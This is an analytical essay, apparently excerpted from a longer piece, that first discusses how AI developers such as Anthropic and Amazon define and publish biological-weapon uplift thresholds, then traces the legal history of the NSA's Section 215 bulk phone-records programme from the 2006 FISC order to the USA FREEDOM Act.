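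The Opus 4 trial is perhaps the best argument against a fixed number. If 2.8 times had been a binding rule, and this trial the only evidence, Anthropic would have released the model without the stronger safeguards, but it used its judgement and was more cautious. A number set for one proxy can also overstate the risk, since a score of 4.16 times on computer-based problems looks alarming even though laboratory work showed no clear effect. On this view, a developer that publishes a figure too early gives the public false precision.

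Anthropic tried to be more specific in its first framework, which prescribed tests in advance and required a sixfold safety buffer between a model and the next threshold. It dropped both in October 2024, saying that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too strict, and that the science could not support a precise buffer. The current version still does not specify in advance which evaluations will be decisive.

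Anthropic conceded in its February announcement that the ambiguity had left it with only a "weak external case" for joint action. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a public event it could use to persuade governments and other companies to act, but it could not say definitely that a model had crossed one. A suspicion was enough for Anthropic to add safeguards to its own products, but it was not much use for convincing a competitor.

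In May 2025, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, published by the industry's Frontier Model Forum, compared the wording used by six member companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. It found that all were roughly asking whether a model significantly enables people with limited expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, and called this an emerging consensus. But nobody had defined "significantly", and the Forum acknowledged that developers "must still exercise judgment" about how much uplift is acceptable. It warned that this subjectivity could make companies' safety benchmarks hard to compare, and suggested that agreeing on a meaning for "significant" might be useful. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues, reporting a trial that the Forum had helped to fund, wrote that there was still no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices.

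### Does uncertainty rule out a provisional number?

Uncertain measurement makes it hard to know which number is right, but a provisional number doesn't have to be right as long as others can see it, test it and object to it. Researchers already use conventions such as the 5% significance level and 80% statistical power, because a shared threshold is easier to check than a private one, even if it is slightly arbitrary.

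Amazon has published such a line. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study by Amazon staff and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, set out to make the phrase "material uplift" in Amazon's framework measurable. They had 527 non-experts write attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios, and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Under their rule, uplift is material if the improvement on at least one measure passes two tests:

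- it is statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for making many comparisons;
- it is at least 10% of the measure's full range.

The improvement must pass both tests in each of two comparisons. The first is between people who planned from scratch with the model and people who planned from scratch without it. The second is between the same people's plans before and after they got access to the model. Only the radiological results passed. Amazon retrained the model and updated its content filters. In retesting, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

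The rule may well be too lenient, but a critic can show exactly where, which nobody can do with the word "material" alone. The second test requires a gain of ten points on a scale from 0 to 100%, so the nine-point gain in Heron's first trial would fall just short. On the harder test, where 2% succeed without the model, success could rise almost sixfold, to 11.9%, without counting as material. The rule also requires uplift in both comparisons, so a model that helps people greatly when they start from nothing but adds little to a finished plan would not meet it. Gupta and colleagues chose two of their other cut-offs in discussion with experts, and expect that the values will need recalibrating as models improve.

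Anthropic's own practice supports this. In the Opus 4 system card, it divided the results of another biology test into three zones: a score below 50% ruled the threshold out, a score above 80% ruled it in, and anything between called for more evaluation. The two uplift bars, at 2.8 and five times, also left a middle zone for judgement. A scheme like this allows for borderline cases, and it would not have prevented Anthropic from being more cautious than the lower bar required. For automated AI research, Anthropic published a multiple in the framework itself despite the difficulty of applying one. It has since revised the definition openly, admitting in July that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

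A more serious objection comes from researchers who doubt that uplift trials should produce verdicts at all. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, concluded that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for this work, because nobody currently uses the studies for a simple "go/no-go" decision and a description of how people behave with AI is more informative. That is a good reason to collect more than a pass or a fail, but a developer applying a framework still has to decide whether to add safeguards. If no single trial can settle that, the developer needs a method for reaching a decision from the descriptions, and it could publish that method even if it contained no threshold figure.

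Better measurement also would not settle how much extra risk is worth accepting. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 166 experts on 98 statements about thresholds. The experts generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and that AI companies should not set them alone, but they reached no consensus on how to justify any specific threshold. They also thought that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. If choosing a number partly means deciding how much risk is acceptable, waiting for the science to mature leaves that decision with the developer.

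Some of the gaps have little to do with scientific uncertainty. A developer can state its baseline, the number of attempts it allows and the smallest effect its trial could detect without knowing anything about future models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in May 2025 Anthropic still assessed help with known weapons against the online resources of 2023 and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year. Anthropic's current framework gives no baseline for known weapons, and uncertainty about uplift does not explain its removal. Companies may have other reasons for vagueness, such as keeping useful information from attackers or avoiding a clear standard that a regulator could enforce, but the published record does not show how much weight any company gave them.

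The missing baseline now matters less to Anthropic than it did. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons and applied the corresponding protections, but judged that the model could not help with novel ones. The threshold for novel weapons concerns well-funded teams of trained scientists, and no developer could recruit 590 such teams to work with the model and 590 to work without it. Anthropic will have to rely on expert opinion and indirect tests to decide whether a model meets that threshold, however good uplift trials become.

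## How did "relevant to an authorized investigation" come to cover nearly all phone records?

Government lawyers proposed the broad reading of Section 215 in 2006 for a programme that already existed, and the FISC accepted it without giving reasons in its order. Immature science had little to do with this reading, because judges had been applying the word "relevant" for generations before the National Security Agency (NSA) collected anyone's phone records, and they did not need scientific tests to do so.

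### From the 1998 law to the 2006 amendment

Congress first let the FBI ask the FISC for business records in 1998. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, that law covered only common carriers, lodgings, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. The FBI also had to present "specific and articulable facts" suggesting that the records concerned a foreign power or its agent. The term "foreign power" includes international terrorist groups.

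Section 215 removed both restrictions in 2001. The FBI could now seek "any tangible things", and it only had to specify that it wanted them for an authorized investigation. Congress added the relevance requirement when it renewed the provision in March 2006. The FBI then had to state facts showing "reasonable grounds to believe" that the things it wanted were "relevant to an authorized investigation (other than a threat assessment)", and a judge had to agree. A threat assessment is an early inquiry that the FBI can open without particular facts to justify it.

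The amendment also made records presumptively relevant if they were about a foreign power or its agent, a suspected agent under investigation, or someone in contact with such a suspect. Each category starts from a known group or person.

The amendment was stricter than the 2001 text but looser than the 1998 text. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the FBI's Use of Section 215 Orders* describes the changes in the law as lowering the threshold to relevance. The members of Congress who negotiated the final wording called it a clarification and wrote that they did not intend to stop the FBI from obtaining things it could already obtain, which gives a broad reading some support. But the public debate never mentioned that officials were preparing to use the provision to collect the nation's phone records, so most legislators had no reason to ask whether "relevant"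 would prevent it.

The NSA had been collecting those records since October 2001, when President George W. Bush secretly authorized it to gather phone and internet metadata in bulk without court orders. In July 2004 the FISC approved the internet collection under a different provision, which also required relevance. The government brought the phone collection to the court only after press scrutiny of the NSA's surveillance. In December 2005 *The New York Times* revealed that the NSA was intercepting the content of international calls and emails, and early the next year *USA Today* was investigating the phone records. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the phone companies grew concerned about handing over records, and the government sought a court order compelling them to continue. The order, obtained in May 2006, let the NSA keep collecting the same records without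 interruption. Officials therefore knew which records they needed "relevant" to cover before they argued to a judge that it did.

### The argument of May 2006

The explanation is in the U.S. Government's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Application for Certain Tangible Things*, dated 23 May 2006, less than eleven weeks after the amendment became law.

The lawyers first defined the word, writing that information is relevant if it "bears upon, or is pertinent to" an investigation. They cited two dictionaries, the federal rules of evidence and a 1978 Supreme Court decision on civil discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents. In civil discovery, material is also relevant if it could reasonably lead to other material bearing on the case. After the leak, the U.S. Government's white paper *Bulk Collection of Telephony Metadata Under Section 215* (2013) added a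 comparison with criminal and administrative investigations, including those by grand juries, which can demand documents while they decide whether to charge someone.

The lawyers then argued that the government had little to prove, because the statute required only "reasonable grounds to believe" that the records were relevant. In its 2004 ruling on internet metadata, the FISC had called relevance a relatively low standard and said that judges should defer to the executive branch's considered judgement about threats to national security.

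The factual argument was that terrorists use telephones, so records of their calls must be among the billions that phone companies hold. Investigators could not say where, but "we do know that they are there". To find them, the NSA wanted to use contact chaining, in which an analyst starts with a suspicious number, looks up every number it has been in touch with, and then looks up those numbers' contacts. Agents who find a phone on a captured suspect can trace its calls from years earlier only if somebody has kept the records of everyone it might have called. Without an archive, the FBI would have to request one number's records, read them, and then send a new request for each contact. Phone companies generally kept records within easy reach for no more than two years, so some of the records the FBI needed would no longer be available.

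The lawyers concluded from this that all of the records were relevant, because "the success of this investigative tool depends on bulk collection". They acknowledged that a substantial portion of the records would have nothing to do with terrorists. Under their argument, even a call to a dentist was relevant, because the search method required a complete set of calls. They also tied the archive collectively to more than 1,000 open FBI national security investigations, rather than to a single one.

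The last step is the weak one. The statute required relevance, and even if the NSA could not search effectively without the full archive, that shows only that the archive was useful. If whatever a search method needs counts as relevant, the investigator's choice of method determines how much the word covers. The memorandum's discussion of relevance gave no reason why other kinds of records would not also be relevant once someone had built a tool to search them.

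### Limits on use in place of limits on collection

The lawyers prepared a second argument in case the court thought that records of unrelated calls were irrelevant. They wrote that Section 215 did not require a request to cover only strictly relevant records. If the court wanted the request to be better tailored, they argued, it should weigh the government's interest against the intrusion on privacy, as the Supreme Court had done in cases about drug testing in schools. The government's interest was in preventing attacks that could kill thousands of people, and the intrusion was the collection of records of dialled numbers, which the Supreme Court had held in 1979 were not protected by the Constitution.

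The government also promised that very few of the records would be looked at. The NSA estimated that trained analysts would see 0.000025% of them, or one in four million. The government would collect records broadly, but rules would restrict their use to finding terrorists.

The promised rules placed real limits on what the government did with the records after acquiring them. But as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board pointed out, the relevance requirement restricts which records the government may acquire.

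The memorandum also left out several legal problems that the board later identified. The lawyers relied heavily on the 2004 internet order without discussing that it covered only channels relatively likely to carry messages of interest to counterterrorism, while the phone request covered every call record the named companies created. They did not discuss whether Section 215 allows a court to order companies to hand over records that do not yet exist, or to send them to the NSA when the text mentions only the FBI. Another statute forbids phone companies to share customer records with the government except in listed circumstances, which do not include a Section 215 order. The government did not raise that problem with the court until late 2008. The 2006 proceedings had no opposing lawyer who could have raised these points.

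### What the order allowed

Judge Malcolm Howard approved the application on 24 May 2006, the day after the date on the memorandum, without issuing an opinion. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Application of the Federal Bureau of Investigation for an Order* (2006) is ten pages long, and most of it sets out rules for handling the data. The finding on relevance is one sentence that repeats the statute's wording but changes "an authorized investigation" to "authorized investigations".

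Until it expired in August, the order required the companies to give the NSA all their new call records every day. The government then applied for the first of many renewals. The NSA could keep the records searchable for five years and then had to destroy them. Analysts could start a search from a number only if there was "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was associated with a named terrorist organisation. One of seven NSA officials had to approve each search, and the agency's lawyers had to review searches starting from numbers that Americans were thought to use.

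This test also contained an elastic term. The FISC never explained in its orders what it means for a number to be "associated with" a terrorist organisation, and the NSA wrote its own criteria. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board gives an example of reasonable suspicion in which one intelligence report shows that a man emailed a known suspect to further a terrorist plan, and another report supplies his phone number. For an American, speech or worship could not be the only basis for suspicion, but attending a particular place of worship could count as one factor.

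An approved starting number is called a seed. The NSA could follow contacts up to three steps, or "hops", from each seed. The board illustrates the effect by assuming that every number has 75 contacts and that none of them overlap. The first hop reaches 75 numbers, and the next two reach

75 × 75 = 5,625

75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875.

The internet programme was limited to two hops. The government asked for a third hop for phone records because phones, unlike email accounts, do not receive masses of spam that connect strangers. In the board's example, the third hop multiplied the reach of a search by 75.

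The NSA used slightly fewer than 300 seeds in 2012. With 300 seeds and no overlap, the searches would reach

300 × 421,875 ≈ 127 million numbers.

Real people share contacts, so the true figure would have been lower. The government's estimate of one record in four million measures only the records an analyst would see. Both figures can be accurate, but a judge who heard only the government's would have had a poor idea of how much information a single suspicious phone number could make available.

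The number of leads was much smaller. The government expected to send the FBI about two phone numbers a day, and in the first three years the NSA passed on roughly 2,900 numbers in 277 reports.

From late 2012 the court allowed an automated process that ran searches on every approved seed and put the results in a separate database, the "corporate store". Analysts could search this store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, even with numbers that had not passed the suspicion test. The five-year limit did not apply to search results, and the court's orders did not require the NSA to log searches of the store for auditing. The rules meant to compensate for broad collection therefore applied much less to search results than to the main archive.

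### The violations of 2009

In January 2009, Justice Department lawyers learned at an NSA briefing that the agency had been breaking the central rule since the programme came under the court's supervision. An automated "alert list" compared incoming phone records every day with numbers that interested analysts. According to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, about 11%, had passed the suspicion test.

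The NSA explained that the court had restricted access to "archived data", which within the agency normally meant records that staff had processed and stored for analysts. The alert list checked records as they arrived, before that stage, so the agency concluded that the restriction did not yet apply. Judge Reggie Walton replied that this reading "strains credulity". He found it hard to imagine why the court would have made the protection depend on which database held a record, and wrote that the agency's interpretation would make compliance "merely optional".

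The NSA may still have been honest. "Archived data" did have a technical meaning at the agency, and its director, Keith Alexander, told the court that no single person had fully understood how the system worked. The NSA had built the alert list before the court's rules existed. It also reported that none of the 275 intelligence reports it had issued from the phone records resulted from a search on an unapproved number, although the alert list had prompted 31 of them. Even so, its reading of "archived data" allowed it to keep using the list.

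Further violations came to light that year and the year before:

- Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the records without realising that they were doing so.
- Two analysts used 280 foreign numbers without checking whether they met the suspicion test.
- The NSA approved about 3,000 American numbers as seeds between 2006 and 2009 without the required legal review.
- It put search results containing information about Americans into a database that other intelligence agencies could use.

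In March 2009 Walton wrote that the protective rules had been "so frequently and systemically violated" that this part of the programme "has never functioned effectively". He also wrote that, without those rules, the government could not legally have captured the records in bulk. The case for allowing bulk collection therefore rested partly on the rules limiting how the records could be used, and for more than two and a half years the court had renewed the programme based on a false description of how those rules worked.

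Walton let the collection continue, citing the government's repeated statements that it was vital to national security, but he stopped the NSA from approving its own searches. From March to September the agency needed the court's permission for each number it searched, except where there was an imminent threat to life. The court approved every number submitted. In September, after a review of the whole system, Walton let the NSA approve its own searches again under more detailed rules. The agency also created the post of director of compliance.

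Those changes appear to have helped. Between late 2009 and late 2013 the government reported ten types of violation, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board judged nearly all of them isolated. The two wider ones were accidental. The NSA kept nearly 3,000 files of old records past the five-year limit, and a phone company sent it a large quantity of customers' credit card numbers. A judge who could demand explanations and suspend access was able to enforce the rules on use once he knew what was happening, without the court having to revisit the meaning of "relevant".

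### The opinion of August 2013

After the leak, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court issued its first opinion explaining why the phone programme as a whole satisfied Section 215. Judge Claire Eagan's *BR 13-109 Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013) was issued on 29 August 2013, more than seven years after the first order. By then, the court had renewed the programme 34 times, through orders from 14 judges. Earlier secret rulings had given reasons for the bulk collection of *internet* metadata, and in December 2008 the court had considered how Section 215 fitted with the other statute on phone companies' records.

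Eagan noted that Congress had left "relevant" undefined, so the word had its ordinary meaning, and she accepted the definition from the 2006 memorandum. She then compared Section 215 with the law that criminal investigators use to get similar records, which requires "specific and articulable facts" showing that the records are "relevant and material" to an investigation. Section 215 requires neither such facts nor materiality, and Congress had deliberately removed the requirement for such facts in 2001. Eagan inferred that Congress wanted a lower standard for intelligence work. This argument is stronger than the one from dictionary definitions because it rests on Congress's choices, but it shows only that the standard is low, not how any standard, however low, could admit nearly everything.

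For that step Eagan returned to the 2006 argument, quoting the memorandum's conclusion, and found the whole body of records relevant "out of necessity".

Eagan thought two safeguards balanced the low standard. One was the rules on how the records could be used, and she said the court would not have approved the orders without them. The other was a company's right to challenge an order before the court. No company had ever challenged a Section 215 order, and customers, whose privacy was at stake, did not know the orders existed. Eagan also held that Congress had adopted the court's reading when it renewed Section 215 unchanged in 2011. Her reason was that the executive branch had offered all members access to a classified report on the programme, and she considered it unnecessary to ask how many had read it.

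In its white paper of 9 August, the U.S. Government addressed the missing limiting principle. It denied that its reading would allow the bulk collection of every kind of record, such as medical or library records. It argued that phone metadata was different because the connections between records matter to terrorism investigations and analysts can find them reliably only in a large body of data. That is a reason to leave some records out. However, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which called the FISC's approach an "elastic definition of relevance", pointed out that terrorists also open bank accounts, send money orders and book hotel rooms. Payments link people much as phone calls do, so a test based on connections would not by itself exclude the nation's bank records.

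## Was the Section 215 reading defensible, what did secrecy add, and did the repair hold?

Government lawyers had real precedents for their reading of "relevant", and a federal judge accepted it after hearing both sides in open court. In May 2015 an appeals court rejected the reading because it tied the records to no particular investigation and left nothing that was clearly irrelevant. For seven years, secrecy kept the people with the best reasons to object from learning about the reading, though it did not cause the error. Congress then wrote a stricter test, which ended nationwide collection but still let the government collect hundreds of millions of call records a year.

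### The case for the reading

The U.S. Government's white paper of August 2013 relied mainly on what courts had already allowed. Judges uphold a grand jury's demand for documents unless there is "no reasonable possibility" that the category of material will produce relevant information, so prosecutors do not have to show that each document is relevant. One court let the Securities and Exchange Commission demand a law firm's trust account records for all of its clients, after the agency argued that it could not trace the money otherwise. Another ordered a business to hand over its whole underwriting database, over the business's objection that much of it was irrelevant. Agents with a warrant may copy an entire hard drive and search it for the evidence afterwards.

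The lawyers also argued from the wording and purpose of Section 215. The rules for civil lawsuits refer to material relevant to the *subject matter* of the case, while Section 215 refers to things relevant to an *investigation*. The lawyers read the latter phrase to include whatever an investigation's methods reasonably require. They added that counterterrorism agents often try to identify unknown people before an attack, whereas most criminal investigators examine an offence that has already happened. Congress had also considered requiring a link between the records and a suspected person or foreign power, but left that requirement out in 2006.

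The rejected proposal is good evidence that legislators wanted something broader than a suspect-by-suspect test, but not that they wanted no limit. Suppose the FBI learns of a plan to bomb a particular building with a rented truck but has no suspect. Records of trucks rented nearby that week would be relevant to the investigation, even though nobody could link them to a named person. Congress may have had such requests in mind, and they are far narrower than a request for records of every truck rental in the country.

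The white paper conceded that none of its precedents involved data on the scale of the phone programme, and that they did not show that courts would routinely allow such bulk collection in ordinary cases.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation and a Verizon customer, sued less than a week after *The Guardian* published the court order to Verizon. In December 2013 a federal trial judge in New York dismissed the case. The ruling, *ACLU v. Clapper* (Pauley, 2013), began with an intelligence failure before the attacks of 2001. The NSA had intercepted seven calls from the hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar to an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen, but its equipment could not capture the number he was calling from, which phone metadata would have supplied. Without the number, analysts wrongly concluded that he was abroad when he was living in San Diego.

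Pauley held that the government may obtain a whole category of records if the category is relevant, without first removing the irrelevant ones. He reasoned that nobody could know in advance which call record would matter, and that without all of them the NSA could not be sure it had found the right connections. He compared the programme to a court-approved demand for 15,000 of a doctor's patient files. He also thought that judges should give Section 215 applications only light scrutiny, as they do with other investigative demands.

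The al-Mihdhar example explains why officials wanted phone metadata, but it does little to justify collecting everyone's. The NSA already knew about the safe house, so a targeted order for records of calls between its phone number and American phones could have revealed where al-Mihdhar was.

A month after the ruling, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded by three votes to two that Section 215 did not authorize the programme. It found no evidence of bad faith by any official. Rachel Brand, who dissented, called the statutory question difficult and the government's answer "at least a reasonable reading", which officials in administrations of both parties had reached in good faith. More than a dozen FISC judges had approved the programme, and Brand thought the courts should settle the matter. She also considered it unfair and demoralizing to tell intelligence staff they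 had been acting unlawfully for years.

The other dissenter, Elisebeth Cook, objected that the majority had assigned all of the permanent staff's time to its own report, which made a reply of similar length impossible. Grassley (2014) put that complaint to the board's chairman in *Senator Grassley's Questions for the Record*.

The agreement of so many FISC judges is weaker evidence than the same number of independent rulings would be, because each later judge was asked to continue a program that colleagues had already approved.

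### The missing limit

On 7 May 2015, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, a three-judge panel of the Second Circuit overturned Pauley's ruling. The judges agreed with the government that Congress had wanted to give terrorism investigators powers like those of a grand jury, and that relevance is an easy standard to meet in that setting. They then looked at what had limited the demands that courts had approved.

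| What investigators demanded | What bounded the demand | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for money orders above $1,000 from Western Union's main agent in Kansas City | One agent, and a period of a little over two years | Upheld it, but suggested that the trial judge consider narrowing it |
| A doctor's patient files, bills and appointment books | One doctor under investigation for fraud, and a period of years | Upheld it |
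| Everything in an accountant's three filing cabinets | No subject and no dates | Shortened the period |
| Records of nearly every American phone call | No subject, no suspect and no end date | Held that Section 215 did not allow it |

The court had found the demand for the accountant's cabinets too broad, even though they held far fewer documents than the doctor's files. The test was whether investigators could connect the request to a question they were already asking. The phone companies had to supply new records every day, including records of calls made after the judge signed the order. The Second Circuit knew of no grand jury demand remotely like that.

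The judges mentioned one possible precedent, a phone database that the Drug Enforcement Administration had built using its own power to demand documents. That programme may have needed a similarly broad reading. The agency had since ended the programme, and the court declined to say whether it had been lawful.

The court's central argument concerned the rest of the phrase, "to an authorized investigation". Something is relevant only to a particular subject, so a bank statement may be relevant to a fraud inquiry but not to a murder trial. In its applications, the government listed several terrorist organisations, stated that the FBI was investigating all of them, and declared the phone records relevant to every investigation. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had observed that this differed little in practice from calling the records relevant to counterterrorism in general.

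The government answered in its white paper that the FBI had opened full investigations of the named groups on the basis of specific facts, and that such investigations may examine a group's whole structure and membership. The authorized investigations did exist, but the government never showed why the facts of any one of them called for the records of the whole country. It would have requested the same records whichever groups were on the list.

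The government's reading of Section 215 was harder to defend because Congress had decided that threat assessments did not justify an order. Even for these early inquiries, FBI rules require a reason to collect the information and a rational connection between the information and that purpose. The phone programme gathered records before anyone had an inquiry in mind, so it was further from a concrete investigation than the assessments Congress had excluded.

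The government argued that the records were relevant because its search technique needed them. The Second Circuit said this argument "proves too much", because an agency could then make any record relevant by building a tool to search it. The judges found that this interpretation "defies any limiting principle" and would equally allow the bulk collection of financial records, medical records, emails and social media data. They also looked at other laws with nearly the same wording, including one that lets investigators obtain educational records relevant to a terrorism investigation. If "relevant" covered the records of every phone call, it could also cover every student's file, and nothing suggested that Congress had intended that.

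The court's phrase is a little too strong, because the white paper had offered a limit based on the connections between phone records. But emails and social media contacts would pass that test as easily as bank payments, and the government could drop the limit whenever it found a use for other kinds of records. The limit also had no basis in the statute's text. It came from the government's account of its own analytic methods, so a judge applying it would have had to ask the NSA what its software could do before deciding what the law meant.

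The board had made a related point. Another part of Section 215 already listed the types of things the FBI could request. If "all phone records" counted as a relevant category merely because they were phone records, the relevance requirement would exclude nothing beyond what that list already excluded. Lawyers generally avoid readings that make a requirement redundant.

The judges thought so large a change would have needed clear words from Congress. They quoted the Supreme Court's remark that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", meaning that it does not make fundamental changes through vague or minor provisions. Because they did not decide whether the programme violated the Constitution, Congress could in effect overrule the decision with a new statute, as Judge Sack noted in his concurrence in *ACLU, et al. v. Clapper, et al*.

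The court decided that collecting nearly everything was too much, but it did not say how much would have been acceptable. The national security blog emptywheel made that complaint in the title of a 2015 post, *The Second Circuit Attempts to Reassert Its Non-Definition of Relevant*. The omission did not weaken the ruling, because a court can decide a clear case without setting an exact limit. But an official who later wanted to request one city's phone records, for example, would have found little in the opinion to help determine whether the request was lawful.

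### Did Congress approve the reading by renewing the law?

The government's fallback argument was that Congress had adopted its reading of Section 215 by extending the law in 2010 and 2011, while the phone programme was running. When Congress re-enacts a law without changing it, courts presume that it knew how judges and agencies had interpreted the law and adopted their interpretation. If the presumption applied, the government's reading was lawful whatever "relevant" had meant in 2006.

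The claim had some basis. By December 2008 the intelligence and judiciary committees of both houses had received the original application and order. In December 2009 the Justice Department sent the intelligence committees a five-page classified paper and urged them to offer it to every member of Congress. The paper disclosed that court orders covered "substantially all" of the calls handled by certain companies, including calls within the United States. Both committees made the paper available before the 2010 vote.

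Members could read the paper only in a secure room and for a limited time. They could not copy it, take their notes away, bring their staff or discuss the programme with staff afterwards. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the paper contained no legal analysis of how the programme fitted the words of Section 215. It described the suspicion test analysts had to apply before a search, but not how far a search could spread through a suspect's contacts. It mentioned technical compliance problems without conveying how serious the FISC had found them.

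In 2011 the Senate committee again offered an updated paper to all senators, but this time the House committee did not pass it on to representatives. So dozens of representatives elected in November 2010 voted on the extension without having had a chance to read about the programme.

Pauley called this "problematic" but still found that Congress had ratified the reading, because the executive branch had given Congress the information the law required. He was sceptical of Representative James Sensenbrenner, who told the court that he had not known the programme's full scope and would not have voted to renew Section 215 unchanged if he had. Sensenbrenner had been entitled to read the 2010 paper and, as a long-serving member of the House Judiciary Committee, was also due to receive regular reports on the FISC's significant legal interpretations.

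The Second Circuit rejected the argument that Congress had approved the reading by renewing Section 215. It held that renewal cannot change a statute's plain meaning, and that courts can presume Congress adopted an interpretation only when that interpretation is public. Courts do not ordinarily check how many legislators have read a ruling, because anyone who dislikes it can complain to a representative. If legislators have never heard of it, probably few people minded. The public could not complain about the secret phone programme, so the silence of most legislators was no sign of consent. The dispute that followed the leak was good evidence that Congress had not quietly agreed.

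The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board raised two further difficulties. No judicial opinion explaining the phone programme existed in 2010 or 2011, so members of Congress had no reasoning to adopt. Congress had also only postponed Section 215's expiry date, which the board distinguished from reenacting it.

Sensenbrenner's case shows that some members could have learned more than they did. But one member's failure to read a paper does not amount to approval by a legislature in which many members were not allowed to see it.

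### What secrecy added

Two senators tried to warn the public without revealing classified information. On 26 May 2011, during the debate on renewing the Patriot Act, Ron Wyden said that when Americans discovered how the government had secretly interpreted the act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". Mark Udall said that what most people, including many members of Congress, believed the law allowed and what officials privately believed it allowed "are two different things".

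Neither could say what the interpretation was. A policy analyst who followed surveillance debates closely concluded that Wyden probably meant the tracking of people's locations. According to the board, location data was the one kind of metadata the government was not collecting under the programme. *The New York Times* sued for the classified report to Congress. Pauley, who heard the case, ruled in 2012 that publishing the report would help the country's adversaries evade surveillance.

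In 2010 Wyden complained publicly that "relevant" was "an incredibly broad standard" that could let the government collect information on large numbers of law-abiding people. Three years later, the white paper quoted him and other critics to show that Congress had understood how broad the term was.

Supporters of the programme replied that this was not secret law in any troubling sense, because all three branches of government knew of it. The executive ran it, judges approved it, and congressional committees received reports. Pauley also cited an account of the FISC's process by Robert Litt, the chief lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence. The government first sent the court a draft of each application, which the court's staff almost always returned with questions and concerns for the two sides to work through before the formal filing. On this account, a high approval rate shows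 that officials fixed or dropped weak applications beforehand. Brand went further and denied that an intelligence programme is legitimate only if the public knows its legal justification.

Approval by all three branches does show that the programme was not a rogue operation, but the process left out the people whom the law is supposed to protect. The court's staff could look for flaws in an application, but nobody had the job of arguing that "relevant" could not mean what the government said it meant. The committees could question officials in private but could not consult outside lawyers or ask voters. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board objected that citizens cannot hold representatives responsible for a legal choice that they are not allowed to know about.

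Secrecy also kept the people most likely to challenge the orders, the phone companies' customers, from knowing about them. The companies could contest an order, but the Second Circuit pointed out that they had little reason to, since they would not want to antagonize the government and the law protected them from liability if they complied. Pauley had taken the customers' ignorance of the orders as a sign that Congress never meant them to sue, even if they found out. The Second Circuit thought Congress had not considered what would happen if customers found out.

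Secrecy does not explain the reading itself, though. Pauley upheld the programme after hearing the ACLU's lawyers argue against the government in a public case. Opposing arguments still make a correct ruling more likely, even if they don't guarantee one. The appeals court suggested that it had reached a different conclusion from the FISC partly because it had heard both sides, and former FISC judges told the board that opposing arguments would greatly help them to rule on new programmes. Secrecy also prevents the public from judging an interpretation, even a sound one.

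Secrecy did the most harm by delaying correction. The programme ran under the FISC's orders for seven years before the leak. Once the public knew, an appeals court rejected the reading within 23 months, and Congress changed the law less than four weeks later.

The board thought the government could have disclosed its interpretation without revealing the operation. Before the 2011 renewal, officials could have announced that they read Section 215 as allowing continuous bulk collection, along with the criteria for choosing records and the rules for using them. They could still have withheld the companies' names and the fact that the records were phone records. The FBI already publishes much of its manual on investigative methods, including those for national security cases. Terrorists might have guessed which records were involved, but the disclosure would have let outsiders dispute the meaning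 of "relevant" before Congress voted.

### What the programme yielded

The government's main practical argument was that the NSA needed the full archive to find unknown terrorists. After classified briefings, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported finding no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The Board also found no case in which the programme had directly helped to uncover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack.

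In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, a San Diego taxi driver named Basaaly Moalin. A jury convicted him of sending money to the Somali group al-Shabaab, but he was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit became the second federal appeals court to hold that the phone programme had broken the surveillance statute, though it upheld Moalin's conviction.

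The archive supplied further contacts of known suspects and helped investigators establish that some foreign plots had no American connection. The board found that the first benefit largely duplicated the FBI's own work. It accepted that the second could save time in an emergency, but doubted that this justified collecting everyone's records.

The program's poor record weakens the claim of necessity on which the legal reading depended, though neither a poor record nor a foiled attack could settle whether the reading was correct. For years, no outsider could compare that claim with the program's results.

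### The repair

Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on 2 June 2015, a day after Section 215 had briefly expired. The act kept the word "relevant" but also required every request to use a "specific selection term", meaning one that specifically identifies a person, account, address, personal device or "any other specific identifier". The term also had to limit the request as far as "reasonably practicable".

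Those last two phrases are elastic, but Congress also listed things that would not qualify. The FBI could not use a whole state, city, postal code or telephone area code as its term. It also could not name a phone company unless the company was under investigation. These exclusions clearly barred a request for one city's call records, a question the Second Circuit's opinion had not settled.

For continuing access to phone records, the act defined a selection term more narrowly, as only an individual, an account or a personal device. The companies kept the records, and the government had to persuade the FISC that there was reasonable, articulable suspicion linking the term to international terrorism. It could then obtain records for the target and the target's direct contacts, a limit of two hops where the original programme had allowed three.

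The act also changed how the FISC worked. The court had to set up a panel of at least five outside advocates and appoint one whenever an application raised a "novel or significant" interpretation of the law, unless it found the appointment inappropriate. The government had to review the court's significant opinions for release and publish as much of each as practicable, or at least a summary. These changes addressed the earlier one-sided hearings and unpublished reasoning, but judges still decided which questions were novel or significant, and officials still decided what to redact.

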